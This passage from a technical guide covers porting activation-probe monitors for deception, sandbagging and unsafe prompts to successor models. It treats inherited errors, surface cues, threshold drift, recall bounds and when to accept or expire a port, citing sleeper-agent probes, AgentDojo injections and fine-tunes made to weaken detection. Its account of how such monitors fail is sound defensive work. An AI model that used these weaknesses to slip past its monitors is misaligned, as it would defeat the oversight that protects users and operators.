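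The old training set may contain wrong labels, as Kumar's deception data did. A port can repeat the resulting errors and still get a good test score if the test labels have the same fault. In the safety experiments by Bakker and Louizos, for example, the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled both the training and the test replies, so a port scored higher when it repeated the classifier's mistakes, such as labelling a safe reply unsafe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that labels from a rule of thumb for correctness created an apparent signal that survived the study's transfer controls. A probe's success on a second model is therefore weak evidence that its original labels were right.

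The probe may also have learned a surface cue that accompanied the behaviour in the training texts. Tsatsos tested the probes for unsafe prompts on OR-Bench, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes partly responded to alarming language, and they continued to do so on the successor models.

If the cue and the behaviour coincide in every training example, the data can't show which one a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes trained on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is always the one the task calls for. On one variant of the prompt, a frozen probe and a refitted one were both perfect on held-out examples of the original kind. On trials where the true answer differed from the one the task called for, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. Retraining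 on the same kind of data can therefore produce a probe that relies on a cue the old one didn't use.

Deception probes seem especially prone to this. In an informal 2026 experiment, a researcher trained probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The three datasets came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A 70-billion-parameter model had written all the responses, so the small models were readers in the sense above.

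The probes' average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but their average across 30 tests on a different dataset was 0.47. Probes trained on role-play scored 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. Reversing their scores would have given 0.73 to 0.84, but nobody could tell that the sign was wrong without labels from the new dataset. The role-play data is free dialogue and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about format, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

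A port would carry such a cue to the successor, and a study that varies only the model wouldn't reveal it. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) illustrates this. Nyoma asked three models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for the truth about simple facts, and then for a lie as part of a fiction game. Probes based on each activation's similarity to 48 anchor texts transferred between the three model families with an average AUROC of 0.933. The AUROC fell to 0.821 when a bluffing game replaced the fiction game in either training or testing.

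The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to equalise the lengths, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. A probe that had lost its signal would score about 0.5, so something in the padded prompts must have reversed the ranking. The filler affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so the test can't separate an effect of length from an effect of padding. Nyoma considers the Phi-3 result unresolved.

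Yoo and Skapars (2026) offer a possible remedy for surface cues in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on Apollo's role-play data with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the other datasets. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the first 100. The components the original probe relied on most were not the ones that worked on other datasets. When they used labels from a new dataset to choose the components, a probe trained on role-play needed only 8 to 15 of them to perform nearly as well as one trained on the new dataset.

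An owner who lacks such labels can have a language model choose the components. Yoo and Skapars gave it the eight texts that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. The language model described the contrast and rated how well it would apply elsewhere. Retraining the probe on the 19 components with the best rating in two separate runs gave these AUROCs:

| Test data | Original probe | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with labels |
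|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the other insider-trading task, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. An owner could apply this method to the old model and then port the cleaner probe with the same map. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model, so it is unknown whether the improvement would remain after porting. The gain on sandbagging is also small. Their original probe scored 0.606 there, while the informal experiment got 0.157 with the same model and pair of datasets. The two experiments used different layers, among other differences, so even the direction of such a failure can depend on details of the setup.

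The third source of error is a concept that the old model didn't represent. Suppose the successor writes an attack using a technique for which the old model has the same activations as for harmless code. The old monitor then gives both the same score. Even a perfect map from the successor's activations to the old model's would erase the distinction, even if the successor represents it clearly. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a probe can move between two models through a space of concepts they share, but the proof doesn't cover a concept that only the successor has.

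The owner can tell these sources apart mostly by testing the old model:

| Source | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Experts recheck a sample of the old labels and find errors of a particular kind | Correct the labels, refit the old probe and port it again |
| Surface cue | The old score changes when the cue changes but the behaviour doesn't | Add more varied texts or restrict the components, then port again |
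| Missing concept | A new probe with correct labels fails on the old model but works on the successor | Retrain on the successor |

The first two remedies take little work if the owner has stored the old activations, because the map doesn't depend on the probe. An owner should not port a monitor without testing it if the monitor's score was used to train the successor, since that training may have changed the activations the monitor reads without removing the behaviour.

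### Counting shared misses

With enough trusted positives, the owner can measure inherited errors directly by comparing the mistakes of three monitors on the same texts: the old monitor on the old model, the ported monitor, and a probe retrained on the successor. All three should run at the same false-positive rate, because a monitor that raises more alarms will miss fewer cases.

Suppose that, of 1,000 positives, the old monitor misses 100, the ported monitor 180 and the retrained probe 80. If the ported monitor's and the retrained probe's misses were each independent of the old monitor's, the ported monitor would miss 18 of the old monitor's 100 missed cases and the retrained probe would miss 8.

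| | Misses among the 100 the old monitor missed | Expected by chance | Misses among the 900 the old monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| Retrained probe | 20 | 8 | 60 |

The port misses 90% of the cases that the old monitor missed and only 10% of the others, which is strong evidence that it inherited the old monitor's errors. If the two monitors' misses were independent, the number they shared would have a standard deviation of less than 4, so chance can't explain the overlap. The port's other 90 misses are new and probably come from the map.

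The retrained probe also shares more misses with the old monitor than chance would predict, which suggests that some of the cases are hard for any probe. It catches 80 of the old monitor's 100 misses, including at least 70 of the 90 that the port shares, so retraining would catch most of the inherited misses. A more accurate map would only help with the port's other 90 misses.

The retrained probe is a fair comparison only if it doesn't have the old monitor's faults. If the owner trained it by running the old texts through the new model and reusing the old labels, it may have learned the same cue as the old monitor. The 20 misses it shares with the ported monitor could then be inherited too. Fresh labels from a different source make the comparison more reliable.

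A blind spot that appears in both the ported and the retrained probe may not be inherited from the old monitor. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with unanswerable questions, ported probes flagged uncertain wrong answers 15 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones. For the retrained probes, the gap was 21 to 32 points. Confident errors seem hard to detect from the successor's activations with either probe.

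A smaller test can still show that a port has inherited many of the old monitor's errors. With 100 positives and the same rates, the port would share 9 misses with the old monitor, compared with 1.8 expected by chance. The retrained probe would share 2, compared with 0.8, which is too small a difference to interpret. The same method works for counting shared false alarms on harmless texts, which are much easier to collect.

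If there are no trusted positives, the owner can still compare the port's scores with the old monitor's scores on the same transcripts. If they agree closely, the port probably shares most of the old monitor's errors, but the comparison doesn't show how many errors there are.

### Training a new probe on the port's verdicts

An owner without labels gains almost nothing by training a new probe on the port's outputs, even for a million of the successor's responses, if the new probe is linear and uses the same activations. The port's score is already a linear function of those activations, so an ordinary regression on the scores recovers the port itself. A probe trained on the port's yes-or-no classifications will approximate the same boundary, and it would miss nearly the same 180 positives as in the example above.

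Research on weak-to-strong generalization gives some reason to hope for more, because it has found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker one. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes the original experiments, in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models such as GPT-4 on labels from weaker ones such as a fine-tuned GPT-2. These students consistently outperformed their teachers. One explanation, by Lang and colleagues, is that the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that the difference in performance depends on the expected misfit, which is roughly how far the student's predictions stay from the teacher's.

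Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the conditions for students that include linear probes on fixed activations. In the simplest case, the teacher's error splits into a part the student can reproduce, with mean square $E_1$, and a part it can't, with mean square $E_2$. Let $A$ be the error the student would have with perfect labels. Then

$$\text{teacher's error} = E_1 + E_2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + E_1$$

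The student has a lower error than the teacher only if $E_2$ is larger than $A$. For example, with $E_1 = 0.06$, $E_2 = 0.04$ and $A = 0.03$, the student's error is 0.09 and the teacher's is 0.10. When a port trains a linear probe on the same activations, $E_2$ equals $A$, so the student does no better than the teacher.

The student therefore needs to differ from the port in a way that keeps it from copying the port's mistakes. For example, it could read a different layer or the text itself. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier theories give the student: greater capacity, stronger regularization, or a training run that stops before the student has fully learned the teacher's errors. Such differences help most with errors that look like random noise to the student. They help less with errors caused by a surface cue, such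 as a text's length or style, because the successor probably represents the cue at many layers, and a student trained on verdicts that depend on the cue will learn it too.

Porting is a form of weak-to-strong training because it is effectively a regression on the old monitor's scores. The ported monitor can therefore outperform the old one if the old one's errors are hard to predict from the successor's activations. It keeps the predictable errors, including errors caused by most surface cues.

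Equally accurate teachers can pass on different amounts of error to a student. In an example from Li and Cai, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. They also construct two situations that look identical in unlabelled data. A student trained on the same teacher's labels predicts better than the teacher in one and worse in the other. An owner who trains a probe on the port's verdicts therefore needs some trusted labels to know whether the probe is better than the port. These labels are most useful on responses where the two disagree.

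## Setting the alarm threshold and deciding whether to accept the monitor

A ported monitor that ranks texts well still needs a threshold before it can raise alarms. The old threshold may produce far more or far fewer false alarms on the successor, even if the ranking has hardly changed. The owner can correct this by resetting the threshold using ordinary benign texts. But the owner can't use those texts to measure how much harmful behaviour the monitor catches, which is usually what they know least about.

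### How the alarm rate can change when the ranking doesn't

If the scores of benign texts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the false-positive rate at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ on the old model, so 1% of benign texts exceed a threshold of 2.33. If the successor adds 1.3 to every score, AUROC stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the benign mean, and 15% of benign texts exceed it.

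A change in spread can also raise the false-positive rate while barely changing AUROC. If $\sigma$ rises to 1.2 for the benign texts and nothing else changes, the false-positive rate rises to 2.6%. With harmful scores centred on 2, AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.90.

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens in their 18 combinations of public update and dataset. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model and kept it on the new one. For each combination, they averaged the results over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, using one part of each split to set the threshold and the other to test it.

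They define a monitor as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as failing open if the rate falls to half or less. Ten of the 18 cases failed closed, one failed open, and seven stayed between these limits. The table shows six of the cases. The first three use a different set of prompts from the last three, so recall can't be compared between the two groups.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
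|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tune | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tune to preference-trained | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

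In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher than the ratio of these two averages because it is the average of the ratios from the individual splits. On a million benign prompts, the monitor would raise 151,200 false alarms instead of 10,100. A review team with only enough time for the original 10,100 could read one in fifteen of them. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, which was the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 cases.

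The last row is more dangerous because an owner who watched only the number of alarms would probably see it as an improvement. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their old number, but recall also fell by half.

It is hard to predict which updates will change the false-positive rate. In the study's first group, mostly updates from a base model to a chat model, eight of nine cases failed closed, compared with two of nine in the second group, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions. But the two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. In a separate experiment on Mistral-7B, 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data typically left the false-positive rate off by a factor of about 10, compared with 1.6 for general instruction data. Longer training did not increase the error. Each result comes from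 a single training run.

Measuring the false-alarm rate is easier than predicting it. Across all the layers tested in the first group, comparing alarm counts on stored benign prompts before and after the update identified 94% of the layers where the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 2% of the layers where the rate had changed that much.

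### Why the old threshold does not carry through a port

The old threshold can give the wrong false-positive rate on a ported probe, even though the probe's formula includes an offset that would keep the threshold valid if the map were perfect. Shire and Kim tested this for realignment on the two groups of nine updates above and on nine fine-tunes of their own. With a ridge map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine updates of each set. With a rotation, it missed by that much in six, four and three of the nine, respectively. AUROC remained acceptable throughout.

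Part of the problem may be that a regression's predictions vary less than the quantity it predicts. Suppose the ported scores have the same mean as the old ones but only 80% of their spread. The old threshold, which was 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, is then 2.91 of the new, smaller standard deviations above it, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.18%. Recall would fall too. The smaller spread can't be the whole explanation, because changes in mean and spread accounted for the realigned rate in only 56% and 63% of the ridge cases in the first two sets. The owner can still correct the rate by setting a new threshold, without finding the cause.

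### Re-setting the threshold

1. Finish the port first. Changing the layer, the ridge penalty or the fitting texts changes the scores, so it also requires a new threshold.
2. Collect benign texts from the kind of traffic the monitor will see, leaving out any that helped to fit the probe or the map. For a monitor on replies, keep the prompts and have the successor write new replies, then check that these are harmless.
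3. Run the texts through the successor and score them with the ported probe.
4. Sort the scores and choose the threshold. With 1,000 texts and a 1% target, it goes just below the tenth-highest score.
5. Measure the false-positive rate on a second set of benign texts, both overall and for groups that might behave differently, such as programming questions or particular languages.

The owner must also protect the stored texts from tampering, since anyone who can change them can change what the monitor lets through.

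In Shire and Kim's first group, this procedure brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. They applied it to frozen probes, but it uses only the scores, so it should also work for a ported monitor. It doesn't restore the old recall. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, resetting the threshold lowered recall from 79% to 35%, slightly below the original 40%. Across the nine cases, recall ended between 35% and 72%.

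Step 5 matters because an acceptable average can hide a bad result for some users. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's probe flagged benign prompts 1.17 times as often as before overall, but it flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, 2.2 times as often.

Unlabelled live traffic is a poor substitute for benign texts, because the share of harmful prompts in it can change. Shire and Kim tried setting the new threshold at the same rank among the scores of such traffic as the old one. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% between the two measurements, the new threshold was too high, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%. The benign texts also have to come from the right population. *The Base Case*, the study of frozen probes on OLMo-3 and Apertus, found that resetting the threshold on benign inputs from a different population left the false-positive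 rate off target.

### How many benign texts are enough?

A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 benign texts will usually have a true false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, because the threshold depends on the ten texts that happened to score highest. With 5,000 texts, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.3%.

An owner with a strict limit on false alarms can set the threshold more cautiously. Suppose that the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent benign texts. If the true false-positive rate at that score were above $\alpha$, all $m$ texts would have had to avoid the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this below 5%, the owner needs

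$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a general version of this rule, which requires at least 59 benign texts for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These minimums assume the threshold is the highest benign score, which sacrifices a lot of recall. With 1,000 texts, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score gives 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%.

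The texts have to be independent, so ten messages from one conversation don't count as ten texts. The owner should also decide whether the limit applies to messages or to conversations. If each message in a harmless 20-message conversation has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, about 18% of such conversations will raise at least one.

Gao's tests on AI agents show that setting a threshold can fail even when the model stays the same. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain hidden malicious instructions. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% for a monitor that used activations and 20.0% for one that also used the text. The difference was too large to be chance, so the cases used to set the threshold were probably unlike those in the test. Another benchmark had only 23 independent benign task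 templates available, too few to set a threshold for a false-alarm limit of either 5% or 10%, so Gao's procedure set none and raised no alarms. Gao rightly reports this as an abstention rather than a false-positive rate of zero.

### Recall needs positives

A monitor can have a false-positive rate of zero simply because it never fires. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo, yet at its 5% threshold it raised no false alarms and missed all 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instructions.

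To measure recall, the owner needs trusted positives from the successor. If the true recall is $R$, the monitor catches all of $n$ independent positives with probability $R^n$. The lowest recall that would still produce such a perfect result 5% of the time is

$$R = 0.05^{1/n} \approx 1 - \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the monitor catches 30 out of 30 positives, the owner can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 90%. With no positives, $R^0$ is 1 for any recall, so even a useless port would pass the test.

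A monitor is unlikely to catch every positive at a strict threshold (Shire and Kim's figures are 35% to 72%), so the table also gives the 95% lower bound for a monitor that catches 60% of them.

| Trusted positives | Lower bound on recall if it catches all | Lower bound if it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 74% | 30% |
| 30 | 90% | 43% |
| 100 | 97% | 51% |
| 300 | 99% | 55% |

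The bounds apply only to positives like those in the test. If all 30 come from the same kind of incident, the test gives little evidence about other kinds. The owner must not have used any of the 30 to choose the layer, the map or the threshold. The test must also exclude cases that reviewers found by reading the port's alarms, because the port caught all of those by definition.

### Evidence when there are no trusted positives

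An owner without trusted positives can still look for evidence of whether the port works. None of it gives a lower bound on recall, but some of it can show that the port is bad.

| Evidence | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control maps fitted on shuffled pairs do much worse | The port uses a real correspondence between the two models | Whether that correspondence includes the monitored behaviour |
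| Other monitors with trusted labels work through the same map | The map preserves those properties | Whether it preserves this one |
| The port catches positives built by hand | It responds to texts of that kind | Whether it catches the behaviour when the successor produces it unprompted |
| The port agrees with a retrained probe | The two respond to similar things on the successor | Whether both have the same blind spot |

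To make a shuffled control map, the owner pairs each activation from the successor with the old model's activation on a different text, then fits the map as usual. On new texts, a probe ported through the real map should track the old scores far better than one ported through the shuffled map. In Duan's study, shuffled maps made the probes perform much worse.

A second control passes random directions through the real map. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), such directions scored within 3 points of chance when used as sentiment probes, so the ported probe's success depended on its particular direction. But in Anthropic's sleeper agents, the best of 1,000 random directions detected the coming defection almost as well as the real probe. If random directions also do well on the owner's test, the test is too easy to be good evidence that the port worked.

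### Why success with other monitors is not proof

Success with other monitors carried through the map doesn't guarantee that the monitor in question will work, but it is probably the most tempting evidence because the owner can produce a lot of it with little work. On GPT-OSS-20B, the ported mathematics probe failed even though other ported probes did well. When Bakker and Louizos ported probes to this model, those that predicted the correct answer to trivia questions had an average AUROC of 0.944 across six versions of the datasets, compared with 0.896 on the models they had used to develop the method. Probes that predicted which answer the model would choose averaged 0.986.

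The twelve trivia results show that one kind of monitor transfers well, but the tests were too similar to count as twelve independent successes. All of them used multiple-choice questions and applied the monitor just before the model answered, whereas the mathematics probe used the first part of a long solution.

The same map can also preserve one property and lose a closely related one. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, a map fitted on ordinary questions kept 77% of a transferred tool's gain on TruthfulQA but only 16% on ARC, another set of questions, and the true figure for ARC could be zero. A sentiment probe carried through that map was 8 points worse than the target model's own probe, but the ported probe matched it when the fitting texts included prompts from the task. This is another reason to include relevant texts when fitting the map, even if the other monitors already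 work.

How the owner trained the probes also matters. Sadeghi and Becker found that well-fitted probes transferred between all their models, but probes close to the difference between the class averages did not transfer to or from Gemma. A check with one type of probe may therefore give the wrong answer about the other. The best check is a monitor that uses the same layer, tokens and training method as the port and detects a similar kind of behaviour.

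Some invented numbers illustrate how informative such a check is. Suppose that 70% of ports like this one work, and that a similar monitor passes the test in 95% of cases where the port works and 60% of cases where it doesn't. A pass then raises the probability that the port works from 70% to only 79%, while a failure lowers it to 23%. Passing many more tests of the same kind would add little, because a map that preserves one trivia probe usually preserves other trivia probes too.

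### Positives built by hand and a second probe

Hand-built positives are most convincing when each is paired with a harmless text that differs from it as little as possible. For example, to test a monitor for false claims about finished work, the owner could write the same report twice and change only whether the tests had passed. If the ported monitor separates these pairs, topic and length can't be the reason. The owner can calculate a recall bound from 30 pairs, but it applies only to texts of this kind.

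The positives should also cover each category that matters. Shire and Kim tested this on models they had fine-tuned to weaken detection in one category of harm. They kept 47 to 99 labelled prompts for each of three categories and looked for a fall in recall. They found all eight of the most serious cases this way, including three that had passed both the AUROC check and the check on benign prompts. They designed the recall check after seeing the results, so the evidence is weaker than a planned test would give. The check also protects only the categories it covers, and the prompts have to stay secret.

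A retrained probe can help estimate the port's recall even if its labels aren't fully reliable. Suppose reviewers confirm 50 real cases among the retrained probe's alarms, and the port flagged 30 of them. The port's recall on these cases is 60%. Its recall on all real cases is probably lower, because both monitors tend to catch the obvious ones. As the comparison of shared misses showed, the two probes can also agree because they have the same faults.

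### Accept, restrict or reject

The owner should decide what recall and false-positive rate are acceptable before looking at the results. Gao required a recall of at least 80% at false-positive limits of both 5% and 10%. The two best monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, which might have seemed good enough without that requirement, but their recall was only 64% and 72% at the 5% limit and 74% and 78% at the 10% limit.

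If the port meets its requirements on trusted positives, the owner can use it as an alarm. If there are no trusted positives but the other evidence is good, the owner can use the port to choose which responses people review, but shouldn't replace an existing safeguard with it. The owner should reject the port unless it beats the control maps, the frozen monitor and a text classifier at the same false-positive rate. On AgentDojo, adding activations to Gao's text-based monitor didn't help. At the 10% threshold, the combined monitor caught the same positive cases as the text-based monitor alone.

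A ported monitor used only for review can have a looser threshold. If reviewers can read 500 of the 100,000 responses produced each day, the owner can give them the 500 with the highest scores. This removes the risk of too many alarms, but gives the owner no new information about recall.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

Someone outside the team that built the port should check the decision. They should ask for:

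- **The purpose.** What behaviour is the port meant to detect, at what point in the response, and what happens after an alarm?
- **The old labels.** Where did they come from, and how many did an expert recheck?
- **The false-positive rate.** How many independent benign texts support it, do they resemble current traffic, and how does it differ between groups?
- **The recall.** How many trusted positives did the port catch, out of how many, and what is the lower bound? If there were none, the report should state that recall is unknown.
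- **The alternatives.** How do the frozen monitor, a retrained probe and a text classifier do on the same texts at the same false-positive rate?
- **The failures.** Which control maps and other monitors did the team test, including those that gave bad results?
- **The inherited errors.** How many of the old monitor's known mistakes does the port repeat?
- **The stored texts.** Who can change the benign texts or read the secret positives?
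- **The expiry.** On what date, or after what event, does the approval end?

### When the port expires

After any change to the successor's weights, the monitor should lose its approval until the owner has repeated the tests. Duan recommends retesting after every fine-tune and a quick check after quantization, while Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate again after every update. Monitors on replies should be retested first, because in a small comparison by Duan their AUROC fell by 0.082 after updates, compared with 0.030 for monitors on prompts.

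Changes to the chat format or the default system prompt should count as updates too. In three of Shire and Kim's cases, the format changed along with the weights, and the probe flagged 2.4 to 10.4 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts. Shire and Kim couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the format. Hardware changes seem to matter much less. Running the same Mistral model on a different type of GPU changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3% of its value.

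The approval should also end when the owner has enough trusted positives to train a better probe. That may never happen, so the approval needs a fixed end date too. No study shows how long a port stays reliable as traffic to an unchanged model shifts. Three months might be reasonable for a monitor whose recall is unknown, and a year for one that has passed a test on 100 trusted positives.

When another successor arrives, the owner should port the original probe directly to it instead of porting the already ported probe. If each port keeps 85% of the AUROC's margin above chance, an AUROC of 0.97 falls to 0.90 after one port and to 0.84 after two. A direct port avoids combining the errors of two maps, but the owner can do it only if they have kept the original probe, the fitting texts and the old model's activations on those texts.
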